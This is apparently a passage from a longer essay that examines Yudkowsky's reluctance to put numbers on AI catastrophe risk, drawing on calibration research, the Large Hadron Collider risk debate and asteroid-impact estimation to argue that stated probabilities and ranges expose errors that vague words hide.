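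Extinction in general is different because it could happen in many ways. People tend to overestimate the chance that several events will all happen, which is only 48% for seven independent events with a 90% chance each. They tend to underestimate the chance that at least one of several events will happen, which is 52% for seven independent events with a 10% chance each. The same person could therefore overestimate the probability of one detailed story about AI and underestimate the danger from all the ways AI might go wrong.

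The conjunction fallacy is a poor argument for avoiding numbers, because numbers make it visible. If both groups of forecasters had called their events "unlikely", nobody would have noticed the mistake.

### The twenty-to-one rule

Yudkowsky wrote that when experts put the chance of some disaster at "a million to one", the right figure is "probably more like 20 to 1", unless they have actuarial data or have calculated the odds from a precise and well-confirmed model. He added that this was not an exact conversion. The 20 to 1 figure is rather generous to the experts, given that people who claimed a million to one in the 1977 experiment should have claimed nine to one.

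He made an exception for calculations that deserve trust. Nobody doubts that a lottery ticket can have one chance in a hundred million of winning, and lottery companies would go bankrupt if the arithmetic were wrong. But careful calculations can still be wrong. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test expected a yield of four to eight megatons and got 15, because they had left out a reaction in lithium-7. Lord Kelvin wrongly concluded from several independent calculations that the Earth could not be as much as 40 million years old.

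The rule replaces one number with another. If a scientist with no data says that the odds against an AI catastrophe are a million to one, the rule raises that negligible risk to about one in 21, or nearly 5%, which most people would find alarming. Likewise, if somebody is a million-to-one sure that an unfriendly AI would destroy humanity, the rule lowers that confidence to about 95%.

This rule cannot be applied as a formula, though. If an expert gave odds of a million to one against each of a hundred mutually exclusive ways for the world to end next Tuesday, raising each chance to 5% would make the total 500%. The rule is a reminder that most people who quote such odds lack good grounds for them, and it has to be weighed against whatever else we know.

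The chapter does not single out AI as a risk that should not have a number. Yudkowsky wrote that anyone who wants the yearly probability of an asteroid strike must study astronomy and the historical record, so he accepted figures that had a proper basis. He ridiculed his own earlier 90% forecast about the arrival of AI because he could not say where the numbers had come from, and elsewhere he advised against inventing figures. But people can be overconfident even when excellent data exist, as the doctors were, so a lack of data is a separate problem from overconfidence.

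It is reasonable to think that experts are overconfident and that those who study superhuman AI have neither records nor a tested model. These premises show only that such experts should be much less sure than they feel. They do not show that the experts' figures would be worthless or that they should give none, although a reader might still draw that conclusion from his work.

### Extreme figures and moderate ones

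In the 1977 experiment, people who gave odds of 2:1 or 3:1 needed little correction. So the experiment does not imply that an AI researcher's estimate is badly wrong if it puts the chance of catastrophe between 25% and 75%, though it does imply that the researcher should not say 99.9% or one in a million.

But the line between moderate and extreme may be lower than 3:1 for harder questions. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) reports 63,130 judgements from 1,894 military and civilian officials, mostly at advanced military colleges, from more than forty NATO allies and partner countries. The officials estimated the chances that statements about world affairs were true, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. Statements they gave a 90% chance were true only 57% of the time, and statements they gave a 10% chance were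 true 32% of the time. When they were completely certain, they were wrong in more than a quarter of cases.

Friedman scored each answer by the squared difference between the stated probability and the truth, counting a true statement as 1 and a false one as 0, so lower scores are better. Someone who answers 50% to every question scores 0.250. The average official scored 0.280, and 68% of the officials would have scored better by answering 50% every time.

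This is stronger evidence for silence than anything in Yudkowsky's chapter, but it does not show that the officials knew nothing. They were good at telling which statements were more likely to be true, and they lost the benefit by being too sure. Take the statements that they rated at 90%, of which 57% were true. Their average score on these was

0.57 × (1 − 0.9)² + 0.43 × (0 − 0.9)² ≈ 0.354.

If the officials had said 57%, their score would have been about 0.245, slightly better than the 0.250 for professing ignorance, so even the corrected figure carries little information. But 96% of them would have scored better overall if they had been less certain about every answer.

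The officials answered quickly, as part of a course, and their everyday work might be better. Friedman mentions an earlier study of 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts, who were underconfident. In the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament for volunteers, events that people rated at 95% happened about 85% of the time, which is a much smaller error.

The old finding of overconfidence has held up, with exceptions. The Behavioural Insights Team, a consultancy that applies psychology to public policy, reviewed the research in 2025 and found that overconfidence is the norm. In recent surveys of representative samples, 80% to 90% of people were overconfident about general knowledge. But general-knowledge questions may exaggerate the problem. According to the textbook *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making*, they produce relatively high overconfidence, whereas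 bridge experts, professional oddsmakers and American weather forecasters show little or none. Yudkowsky reported an experiment in which people were underconfident. Twenty-four people choosing between two job offers were on average only 66% sure which they would take, yet 23 took the one they had thought more likely.

### "Almost certain" is a confident estimate too

Leaving out the number does not remove the overconfidence, because people can be just as overconfident in words. Friedman had some of the officials answer with terms American intelligence agencies recommend, such as "likely" and "almost certain", and collected 13,480 of these verbal judgements. Statements the officials called "almost certain" were false 32% of the time, and those they gave a "remote chance" were true 12% of the time. The subjects whom Alpert and Raiffa asked for "astonishingly" low and high values also did no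 better than those given a percentage.

In 2001, Yudkowsky wrote that an unfriendly AI loose on the Internet is "definitely" a total loss for humanity. He had no data on superhuman AI and no tested model, and calibration research gives reason to distrust such claims. If overconfidence is a reason to avoid writing "99%", it is equally a reason to avoid writing "definitely".

The officials also tended to overestimate the chance that a statement was true. Friedman randomly asked some of them, for example, whether the Islamic State had killed more civilians than Boko Haram since 2010, and asked others whether Boko Haram had killed more than the Islamic State. The average answers to the two versions should add up to 100%. Across 280 questions they added up to 110% on average, and they exceeded 100% on 244 of them. People seem to find it easier to imagine how a statement might be true than how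 it might be false.

If this carries over to AI, anyone who asks experts only for the chance of a catastrophe will get answers that are somewhat too high. Asking half of them for the chance of no catastrophe would show how large the effect is. Yudkowsky suspected a bias in the opposite direction, because people find it hard to take seriously a disaster that has never happened. Both biases could be real, and people can correct for them only once they have an estimate.

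### Can people learn to be better calibrated?

Training helps, but not enough to make people's extreme figures trustworthy. In Alpert and Raiffa's second experiment, a new group answered a set of questions, saw their results and received a long explanation of calibration. The share of true values outside their 98% ranges then fell from 34% to 19%, which was still more than nine times the correct 2%.

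Skill learned on one task may not carry over to another. In *Training for calibration*, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) found that their training carried over modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others. About a third of their subjects seemed to need no training, at least on some of the tasks.

Later results are more encouraging. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) covers a four-year series of forecasting tournaments sponsored by American intelligence agencies, in which less than an hour of training consistently made forecasts 6% to 11% more accurate than those of an untrained group. According to the Behavioural Insights Team, Moore and colleagues found in 2017 that an hour's training halved overconfidence and that the benefit lasted into the following year. The trainees had learned to look at how often similar events happen, to average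 several judgements and to use simple models where they could.

Friedman's training took only two minutes. A randomly chosen group of officials read that earlier participants had been badly overconfident and that almost all of them would have done better with less certainty. This group's average score was 0.274, against 0.291 for the others, where lower is better. The trained officials would still have done better on average by answering 50% every time.

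Nearly all of the improvement, 91%, came from greater caution. In a 2024 study of intelligence analysts by Megan Kelly and David Mandel, training helped on a task where the analysts had been overconfident, but made them even more underconfident on a task where they had already been underconfident. They may have learned only to lower their confidence, without getting better at judging when they were right. Lowering confidence is still useful for someone about to write "99.9%", but it would be harmful advice for someone who is already too hesitant.

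Good calibration seems to depend on frequent feedback. When American weather forecasters say there is an 80% chance of rain, it rains about 80% of the time. They make thousands of forecasts and often learn within hours whether they were right, whereas doctors may wait much longer to learn whether a diagnosis was correct. People who forecast the fate of humanity get no such practice. They could practise on nearer questions, such as whether an AI will pass a certain test by next year, though Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's results are a reason to doubt how far the skill would carry over.

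### Ranges and admitted ignorance

A writer who does not trust a single figure can give a range. A reader in 2008 who saw "between 5% and 60%" would have known that the writer considered catastrophe neither negligible nor nearly certain. Yudkowsky's "probably the single most dangerous risk we face" does not convey even that. Since people make their ranges too narrow, the writer should choose a wider range than feels natural, and should set both ends before thinking of a best guess to avoid the mistake of the Substance P expert.

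Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, proposes separating what the evidence supports from what nobody knows. He imagines a six-sided die of which we have seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank. The evidence supports a star to the extent of 1/6, because we know of one star among six sides, and counts against a star to the extent of 2/6. The remaining 3/6 is ignorance. If asked for a single probability, we might say one third, but that counts only the sides we have seen.

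An AI expert could report three such figures instead of one. Suppose the expert says that the probability of catastrophe is 25%. The evidence could be 0.25 for and 0.75 against, with no ignorance. It could also be 0.001 for and 0.003 against, with 0.996 ignorance, because a quarter of the evidence still points to catastrophe. A government might prepare for the danger in the first case and pay for research in the second.

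This improves on a bare 25% and addresses the worry that a precise figure hides how little its author knows. It does not prevent overconfidence, because people can also misjudge how much they know, and someone who reports 0.1 of ignorance may have 0.9. A government deciding how much to spend must also still find a way to weigh the ignorance against the evidence.

### Yudkowsky's warning

Yudkowsky called the research on calibration "dangerous knowledge" because people are tempted to use it only against those they disagree with. He said he avoided discussing it unless he had first explained confirmation bias, the habit of looking for evidence that supports what one already believes. In one experiment he cited, Charles Taber and Milton Lodge gave students arguments for and against gun control and affirmative action. The students spent more effort attacking the arguments they disliked, and those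 who knew most about politics were the most prone to this because they could draw on more counterarguments. Someone who learns about overconfidence has one more objection to raise against unwelcome views, and may change their mind more slowly as a result.

An AI researcher in 2008 who called catastrophe practically impossible was making an extreme claim without data. Yudkowsky did the same when he treated catastrophe as practically certain once somebody had built an unfriendly AI. Anyone who discounts one of these claims for that reason should also discount the other. But a person can be far too sure that AI is dangerous and still be right that it is, and Yudkowsky told readers to look for factual mistakes in an argument before accusing its author of a psychological one.

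He could have discounted his own claim and still stated a probability, and his overall estimate would not have changed much. P(C | A) is the chance of catastrophe if somebody builds superhuman AI without a Friendly design. The twenty-to-one rule suggests reducing it from nearly 1 to 0.95, and the 1977 results might suggest 0.75. Even the larger reduction would lower unfriendly AI's contribution to the total danger by only about a quarter. That contribution depends much more on P(A), the chance that somebody builds such a machine, and he could have given a moderate figure or a wide range for P(A) without claiming to be certain.

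## Why did Yudkowsky say that "numbers should come from numbers"?

Yudkowsky said he left out percentages because he would have had to invent them. He gave this reason in *When (Not) to Use Probabilities*, posted on *Overcoming Bias* on 23 July 2008, six days after the launch of the book that contains his AI chapter. He wrote that his posts generally used words like "maybe", "probably" and "surely" because made-up figures such as 40%, 70% and 95% would look silly. He also thought he would reason worse if he used them.

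Yudkowsky said that "numbers should come from numbers" because he thought it misleading to present a feeling as if it were the result of a numerical method. A lottery company can state the chance of winning because it can count its tickets, but someone who consults a feeling and reports "70%" has not used any such method.

### Catching a ball

Yudkowsky thought the laws of probability govern all good reasoning, but that people usually can't do the calculations. In the essay he connected this with P ≠ NP, the conjecture that some problems have solutions that are easy to check but hard to find. When somebody quoted the sentence years later in *What makes a probability question "well-defined"? (Part II)*, he called it "a strange thing for my past self to say", because the conjecture is unrelated to the difficulty. The real difficulty, he explained elsewhere, is that an exact calculation requires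 working out how likely the evidence would be under every possible hypothesis, and no computer can do this if every computable world counts as a hypothesis. His argument still holds after the correction, because the calculation is infeasible either way.

People manage without the calculation because the brain has other ways of handling uncertainty. One reader of the essay described how fielders catch a ball by moving so that its apparent direction stays the same. This works without assigning a probability to each place the ball might land. Yudkowsky thought that people who turn a feeling into a number may lose the benefit of these abilities. They also gain no accuracy, because events that someone judges by gut feeling to be "one in a thousand" do not happen once in a thousand times.

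*What makes a probability question "well-defined"?* gives a sympathetic version of this argument. Suppose you want to know the average roll of some unfamiliar dice, and a friend who knows the answer gives you a complete scan of his brain. The scan contains the information you need, but you have no idea how to get a number from it. The essay compares this to consulting your own brain. It may contain a best estimate, but any number you give is likely to be made up.

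But the fielder is a poor model for someone judging whether AI will end the world. Fielders have caught thousands of balls and seen at once when they missed, while nobody has practised on superhuman AI, and Yudkowsky argued in the AI chapter that people's instinctive picture of an AI is badly wrong. Fielders also only have to act, whereas writers have to tell other people their judgment. Yudkowsky wrote that there is "nothing privileged about uncertainty that is expressed in words". That objection applies to "probably" as much as to "70%", because both are attempts to put the feeling into words.

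### Dutch books

A Dutch book is a set of bets that loses money whatever happens, although each bet looks fair to the person who accepts it. Suppose a fielder is 60% sure that the ball will land in the left half of the field and 60% sure that it will land in the right half. The fielder would then consider $60 a fair price for a ticket that pays $100 if the ball lands on the left, and the same price fair for a matching ticket on the right. Buying both tickets costs $120 and pays back $100, so the fielder loses $20 wherever the ball lands.

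People whose degrees of belief obey the laws of probability cannot lose in this way, which is a standard argument for obeying those laws. Refusing to state numbers does not prevent such losses. Yudkowsky imagined offering someone a choice between $10,000 if the ball lands in a certain square and $10,000 if a die comes up six. Their choice shows which they think is more likely, and a series of such choices can be inconsistent even if they never mention a probability.

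Yudkowsky accepted this risk. He thought people fall for Dutch books because they "aren't powerful enough to avoid them", and that inventing figures would not make them more powerful. The fielder could remove the inconsistency by changing the estimates to 60% and 40%, or to 10% and 90%. Both pairs are consistent, but at least one is far from the truth. Yudkowsky compared this kind of fix to finding that two maps disagree and scribbling on them until they match.

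Yudkowsky was right that consistency does not guarantee accuracy. Still, he conceded that assigning a number to a feeling can expose mistakes such as the conjunction fallacy, even if it does not show how to correct them.

### The talk in Oxford

He wrote the essay in response to a pair of numbers. Physicists were due to switch on the Large Hadron Collider, a machine built to smash protons together, that September. Some people feared that it might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth, or "strangelets", particles of exotic matter that would convert the planet into more of the same. Physicists replied that cosmic rays cause more violent collisions all the time without destroying the Moon or the stars.

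Yudkowsky had just heard a speaker argue, at a conference on global catastrophic risks, that the physicists' analysis might be wrong. By his account, the speaker put the chance of an error in its theory, model or calculations at 1 in 1,000 or more, and the chance that the collider would destroy the world if there was an error at 1 in 1,000 or more. Multiplying the lower limits gives

1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000.

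With about 6.5 billion people alive at the time, a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone amounts to 6,500 expected deaths, which is an average, since almost certainly nobody would die. Few people would approve an experiment that was sure to kill 6,500 people, and the figure excludes the generations who would never be born.

The speaker, whom Yudkowsky did not name, was Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, and the talk was an early version of a paper. The conference programme lists it for 20 July under the names of Rafaela Hillerbrand, Anders Sandberg and Ord, and Oxford's recording identifies Ord as the speaker. Their abstract has the same title and almost the same wording as the paper they released that October, which the *Journal of Risk Research* published in 2010. Ord had already made the basic point in a blog post that spring, *These are not the probabilities you are looking for*.

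### Model uncertainty

The paper is about the chance that the argument behind an estimate is wrong. This is model uncertainty in a broad sense, but Ord and his co-authors use that term only for mistakes in the model, because the mistake may instead lie in the background theory or the calculations. *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* gives an everyday example. If an election model gives the incumbent a more than 999,999,999 in a billion chance of winning, a sensible reader will be much less sure than that, because election models are wrong far more often than once in a billion.

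Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, put this into a formula. Write D for the disaster and S for "the safety argument is sound". Then

P(D) = P(D | S) × P(S) + P(D | not S) × P(not S).

A safety report gives only P(D | S), the chance of disaster if its argument is sound. Suppose a report puts this at one in a billion, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster if it is. The total chance of disaster is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

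Ord and colleagues had some basis for the first 1 in 1,000. They cited an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. They also pointed out that an influential safety analysis for an earlier collider, at Brookhaven in the United States, had about 30 steps. Even if each step had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%. That collider had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed a gap in the case for its safety, which was that the Earth's survival is weaker evidence than it seems because nobody would be alive to observe the Earth's destruction. They corrected the argument and still found a risk of less than one in a trillion a year.

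So the 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw did come from numbers, though imperfect ones, since the retraction figures are for biomedical papers and Ord and colleagues allowed that physics may be less prone to error. The other 1 in 1,000, the chance of disaster if the argument fails, had no comparable support. They admitted that "we really have very little idea" what this value should be. Yet when the chance of a flaw is fixed at 1 in 1,000, as in the table, the answer depends entirely on this value.

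| Chance of disaster if the analysis is flawed | Overall chance | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 10,000 | 650,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million | 6,500 |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1 billion | 6.5 |

Ord and colleagues used the pair of 1 in 1,000 chances only for an imaginary report. They treated the collider more carefully, asking how small its numbers would have to be for the risk to be acceptable. If people would tolerate 1,000 expected deaths and the chance of a flaw was as low as 1 in 10,000, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below about 0.15%. They called these figures illustrative and said that anyone who believed the chance was that low should argue for it. Invented numbers do less harm when used this way, because they show what someone who considers the risk acceptable would have to prove.

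A number calculated from other numbers can be worse than an invented one. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano, who had worked on the collider's safety, spoke in Oxford of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. A physicist can calculate such a figure from a theory, but nobody can be that sure of the theory. Yudkowsky knew about this problem, because he had used the Castle Bravo test to show how badly a careful calculation can fail, but he left it out of his slogan.

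### Three objections and an alternative

Yudkowsky agreed that the analysis might be wrong, and said he would not have objected if the speaker had simply pointed this out. He objected to the numbers because they gave shaky reasoning "an undue air of authority", hid what would happen if people applied the same rule elsewhere, and created the illusion that a new physics paper could change the decision.

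The press soon provided an example of the first problem. The American magazine Reason put a "1-in-1,000 chance" of the end of the world in the headline of its report on the talk, although the article gave this as the chance of a flaw in the underlying theories. *A 1-in-1,000 Chance of Gotterdammerung* now carries a correction, in which Ord puts his overall estimate of disaster between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000,000. As Yudkowsky feared, the number spread further than the reasoning behind it. But Ord could correct the mistake only because he had his own figure to compare with it, rather than a vague phrase such as "a real chance".

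Mangano raised the second objection at the talk. "I can apply that estimate of a 1-in-1,000 chance to everything," he told Ord, who answered that he meant only experiments that threaten humanity's existence. The reporter then asked Ord for another such experiment, and he could not think of one. In the paper, Ord and colleagues considered the extreme case of dropping a pencil. Nobody can prove that this won't destroy the world, but since nobody can suggest how it might, holding on to the pencil seems just as dangerous and the two risks cancel out. A reader of Yudkowsky's essay made a similar point about the collider, asking how likely it was to save the world, for example through a discovery that prevents a later catastrophe, whereas Ord's calculation counted only the deaths it might cause.

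Yudkowsky proposed that people instead debate the general rule of banning physics experiments whenever the arguments for their safety are less than certain. He expected this to remind people of more past cases and make them notice what else the rule would forbid. This is good advice, but it does not remove the need for numbers. No argument is completely certain, so a usable rule needs a limit on doubt, and that limit depends on how often people will apply the rule, since small risks add up.

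His third objection is the weakest. He thought that once people accept "maybe the analysis could be wrong", no further paper can get rid of the doubt, but a further paper can still reduce it. If two independent arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million, and the 6,500 expected deaths fall to 6.5. Ord and colleagues praised a new analysis of black holes, by Steven Giddings and Mangano, for working this way. It gives reasons to think that any black hole would evaporate, then reasons to think that we would be safe if it did not. The arguments must be independent, because two calculations that rest on the same mistaken theory will both be wrong.

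Yudkowsky suspected that the speakers would have used the same figures no matter what physicists had published. He wrote, presumably as a joke, that he could not be sure of this, "but it has a probability of 75%". One reader still found the number useful, saying that without it he would have guessed that Yudkowsky felt more strongly.

### The doomsday lottery

Near the end of the essay, Yudkowsky admitted that his attitudes were inconsistent. He would be much more alarmed by a lottery machine with a known one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world than by the collider, which implies he thought the collider's chance of doing so was below one in a million. But he did not believe he could make a million statements as well supported as "The Large Hadron Collider will not destroy the world" and be wrong only about once, which implies a chance above one in a million. He wrote that he was not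 going to "wave a magic wand" to make the problem go away.

A commenter who used the name Unknown showed that the inconsistency exposes Yudkowsky to a Dutch book. In Unknown's example, each of a million slips of paper names a risk that Yudkowsky considers as remote as the collider. Someone will draw a slip, and the world will end if the danger it names is real. Yudkowsky expects more than one of the million to be real, so he would pay to replace the draw with the lottery machine. But he would rather face the collider than the machine, so he would pay a little more to have the collider decide the outcome, instead of the machine, if its slip comes up. The same is true of every other slip, so after a million such payments he is back with the draw he first paid to escape.

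Yudkowsky accepted the criticism in *Horrible LHC Inconsistency*, posted that September, and added a third conflicting judgement. If the collider would destroy everybody as soon as it worked, people could only see it fail, so a long run of strange failures might be a reason for suspicion. He imagined that each failure was as likely as heads on a fair coin, and thought that after 20 in a row he would want to bet on another failure. The chance of 20 heads in a row is about one in a million. For the failures to persuade him, he must have started with a probability of at least roughly one in a million that the collider would destroy everybody. He still did not know which of his judgements to change.

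Readers suggested several answers. One thought that a lottery machine is more frightening because somebody must have built a device that can destroy the world, and devices sometimes go off by accident. *Advancing Certainty*, a later *LessWrong* post, argues that people in these circles fear overconfidence so much that they overcorrect. Another reader pointed out that anyone can make a million nearly certain statements by predicting that each block of 20 random binary digits will not match a particular sequence. About one such statement in a million will be false. That reply works because the chances are known, unlike those for the collider.

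Another exchange shows how easily people overlook model uncertainty. One reader was ready to make a million statements as confident as the one about the collider, because cosmic rays had been striking the Earth for so long. Another explained that this familiar argument is incomplete, because a black hole made by a cosmic ray could be moving fast enough to pass harmlessly through the planet, whereas some of those made in the collider would be slow enough to stay. Physicists had answered this objection with a separate argument about dense stars. The first reader did not know about that argument, so although his conclusion was right, his reasoning did not justify his confidence.

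This counts against Yudkowsky's position more than he acknowledged. He and his readers found a real conflict in his beliefs about an important risk because they used numbers. If he had written only that the collider was "surely" safe, he would have had the same conflict without knowing it.

### In defence of invented numbers

Robin Hanson, who had started the blog, disagreed with much of the essay. He wrote in the comments that most reasoning about social matters does not begin with numbers, so Yudkowsky's rule would stop him from putting numbers on most of what he thought about. He advised people to "pick a number out of the air" and then revise it as soon as it fits badly with their other numbers. He thought the main danger was anchoring, which makes people revise too little. Another reader replied that if anchoring is so hard to overcome, that is a reason not to pick the number at all.

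Another comment defended the speaker's method on the grounds that the brain cannot multiply feelings. People have one feeling about whether the safety papers contain a mistake, another about what would happen if they did, and a third about whether the collider will destroy the world. The third is unlikely to match the product of the first two, so it is better to guess the two parts and multiply them than to guess the answer.

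People can also derive probabilities from their choices, without claiming to read them off the brain. In *Bayesian Mindset*, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, imagines a ticket worth $100 if fully self-driving cars are on sale by 2030 and nothing if they are not. He would not pay $80 for it or sell it for $20, so his probability is between 20% and 80%. That range is very wide, but it requires less invention than announcing 50%. Karnofsky adds that training improves such estimates quickly, and that people can use figures to tell whether they disagree about what will happen or about what matters. He also thinks the full procedure is too unwieldy for most decisions.

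One critic of Karnofsky's essay imagined sitting down at a poker table without knowing the rules, or even what a card game is. That player should find out what the game is before estimating anyone's hand. This is a better argument for delay than the one about catching a ball, because it shows when to start using numbers, which is once we understand the situation well enough to list what might happen.

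The reluctance may also come from fear of embarrassment. Two months before Yudkowsky's essay, Rolf Nelson asked in *The reluctance to give probabilities* (2008) why people readily give a coin a 50% chance of heads but hesitate to give 50% when the world's best wrestler fights the world's best boxer and they know nothing that favours either. People may decline to give a probability to remind themselves that they have little evidence, or because they expect to learn more later. Nelson leaned towards a third explanation, that they fear looking foolish when somebody points out evidence they missed. Yudkowsky wrote "Think of how silly that would look", which fits this explanation rather well. But he immediately added that the practice would actually be silly, and he published an embarrassing inconsistency of his own in the same essay, so fear of embarrassment can't be the whole explanation.

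### How far does this apply to AI?

The essay does not discuss the danger from AI. In the original version, Yudkowsky was describing his *Overcoming Bias* posts, and only the later book version says "my writing". But his rule clearly applies to AI danger too. In 2008 he had no numerical method for estimating the chance of an AI catastrophe, and he told another reader that he avoided figures he could not calculate because "making up random numbers will produce random decisions".

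That worry is much more serious for the collider than for AI. The case against the collider depended on whether a minute probability was one in a million or one in a billion, and nobody can tell these apart by intuition. The main disagreement about AI was between people who thought catastrophe practically impossible and people who thought it a leading danger, so a rough figure, or a range like Karnofsky's, would have been enough to show where Yudkowsky stood. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) similarly argues that when doing nothing about AI is itself a policy choice, people have to work with rough and disputed expert probabilities, as engineers did before the launch of the space shuttle *Challenger*. It describes the probabilities of AI disaster as "very far from tiny".

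Model uncertainty also affects AI differently. It could only raise the estimate for the collider, because the official figure was already close to zero, but Ord and colleagues noted that it lowers estimates close to 1. Suppose an argument implies that an AI built without a Friendly design is 99% likely to cause catastrophe, but the argument has a 20% chance of being unsound, in which case the danger would be 30%. The overall figure is 0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.3, or about 85%. With the same doubts, a sceptic whose argument implies one in a million should say about 6%. These inputs are invented, but the calculation shows that neither side could keep its extreme confidence after admitting a modest chance that its argument was wrong.

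Yudkowsky's alternative, debating a general rule, suits AI fairly well. People could discuss whether anyone should build a machine more intelligent than themselves without strong grounds for thinking it safe, and they would not need a probability for each project. They would still have to decide how strong the grounds must be. A rule requiring builders only to be "very sure" would not stop the people who worried Yudkowsky most, because they would already be very sure.

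## Can an event that has never happened be given a probability?

Near the start of the AI chapter, Yudkowsky gave another reason for the missing numbers. He thought readers might be tempted to ignore AI because it is the hardest danger in the book to discuss. People can use actuarial statistics to assign asteroid strikes a small yearly probability, and a precise, well-confirmed model to put a tiny upper limit on the probability of proposed physics disasters, such as the one feared at the collider. Neither method is available for AI, and he concluded that this makes AI catastrophes "more worrisome, not less".

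Astronomers give a probability to an asteroid ending a civilisation, though no one has ever seen this happen, so the asteroid comparison is a good test of the question.

### How astronomers estimate the risk from asteroids

Astronomers calculate the risk of a civilisation-ending impact by estimating how often one asteroid should hit the Earth and multiplying by the number of asteroids. This method is only loosely "actuarial", because an insurer counts past car accidents, and there are no past civilisation-ending impacts to count.

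D'Abramo (2010), in *How to defuse Earth impact threat announcements*, describes how astronomers estimate the impact rate for a single asteroid. They create a large set of imaginary asteroids with orbits like those of the real ones near the Earth, calculate how these would move, and count how often they pass close by. They then extrapolate from the near misses to direct hits and divide by the number of imaginary asteroids.

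For small near-Earth asteroids that rate is about 1.5 hits per billion years each, according to Nesvorný and Roig (2017), in *Dynamical Origin and Terrestrial Impact Flux of Large Near-Earth Asteroids*. Roughly a thousand near-Earth asteroids are wider than a kilometre, so we should expect about

1,000 × 1.5 per billion years = 1.5 per million years,

or one hit every 670,000 years. A more detailed model, *NEOMOD 3* (2024), gives an interval of 570,000 to 660,000 years, which is about a 1 in 6,000 chance per century.

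The last step is to work out how large an impact would be catastrophic. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) explain that researchers can use data from nuclear weapons tests and a few assumptions from physics to calculate what size of impact would throw up enough dust to darken the skies and ruin agriculture worldwide.

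These estimates are less settled than Yudkowsky's contrast suggests. For asteroids wider than 10 kilometres, studies of the near-Earth population implied about seven impacts per billion years, while models of how asteroids leave the main belt implied between 0.5 and 1. Nesvorný and Roig found that astronomers had wrongly treated large asteroids as being as likely to hit the Earth as small ones. Large asteroids leave the belt by different routes and are only about half as likely to hit. At the small end, *NEOMOD 3* predicts that an object wider than 10 metres hits the Earth every 40 years, whereas observations of fireballs suggest one every 10 years. Errors of a factor of four or more therefore persist even in a field with excellent physics and thousands of observations. For the largest asteroids, these errors make little practical difference, because even seven impacts in a billion years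 would be very rare.

Astronomers can also give a probability to one particular collision. They never know a new asteroid's orbit exactly, so they take many orbits that fit the observations and estimate the probability that the true orbit hits the Earth. In December 2004 such calculations gave Apophis, an asteroid about 300 metres wide, a 1 in 38 chance of hitting the Earth in 2029. Later observations ruled that impact out.

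An event that has never happened can be given a probability. A collision with the asteroid Apophis would have been as unprecedented as an AI catastrophe, but astronomers could calculate its chance because they understood how asteroids move and knew roughly how large their measuring errors were. For AI, people have nothing comparable to the law of gravity to connect what they can observe today with the event they fear.

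### Does ignorance make a danger more worrying?

Good data about asteroids are reassuring because they show that the risk is small. Without them, we would lose that reassurance, so Yudkowsky was right that a danger nobody can measure may deserve more worry than one reliably estimated at 1 in 6,000 per century. But if the missing data would have shown a large risk, people who lack them worry too little.

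Suppose we have two models of AI, one implying a 1% risk of catastrophe and the other 30%, and we find them equally believable. Our probability is then

0.5 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.155,

or 15.5%. Someone who used to trust the 1% model should become more worried on discovering how little they know, and someone who used to trust the 30% model should become less worried. Ignorance does not push the figure in one direction. Nor should we expect better knowledge to push it in one direction, since research that identified the right model would be as likely to lower our estimate to 1% as to raise it to 30%, and the average of those results is the 15.5% we started with.

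Ignorance is a reason to avoid both very low and very high probabilities, as is the chance that an argument is unsound. In his remark, Yudkowsky applies this only to low probabilities, as a reason not to call the danger negligible. But ignorance is an equally good reason not to call disaster nearly certain once somebody has built a superhuman AI without a Friendly design.

A lack of statistics is not a reason to suspect a danger. There are no actuarial tables for alien landings, and Narayanan and Kapoor point out that nobody would take an 80% forecast of a landing seriously without seeing the evidence. The reasons for fearing AI have to come from arguments like those in the rest of Yudkowsky's chapter. His remark is a sound answer to people who ignored AI because they could not measure it, but it would be wrong as a general rule that the less we know about something, the more dangerous it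 is.

One might also object to reporting 15.5%, since neither model implies it. Bates, in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, argues that "means are misleading" when uncertainty covers several orders of magnitude. Bates puts the risk of catastrophe from an out-of-control AI at about 1.6%, but prefers to say that we more likely than not live in a world where it is below 3%. The average is still the right figure to use for a decision that cannot wait. But when research might reveal which model is right, it helps to know about both, because funding that research first may be better than preparing for an intermediate risk that neither model predicts.

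### Which past events count as similar?

People often estimate an unfamiliar risk by looking at how similar cases turned out. Forecasters call these cases a reference class. The reference-class problem is that any event belongs to many classes, and nothing about the event determines which to use. An insurer might compare a driver with others in the same city or others of the same age. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that this choice might change the estimate by perhaps 20%, which an insurer can tolerate. In 2015 no country had ever left the eurozone, but the psychologist Philip Tetlock noted that a Greek exit could still be classed as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency.

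The problem can arise even for asteroids. D'Abramo proposed judging an asteroid on the official risk lists by asking what share of listed asteroids of that size would ever hit the Earth. For asteroids as big as Apophis, the share was less than one in a million, over 10,000 times lower than the 1 in 38 chance calculated from Apophis's orbit. The later all-clear is only weak evidence for D'Abramo's figure, because a miss was also very likely under the 1 in 38 forecast. In December 2004 the 1 in 38 figure was better supported, because it used astronomers' measurements of Apophis itself. D'Abramo's figure treated Apophis as a typical member of the list, when its calculated chance of impact was already unusually high.

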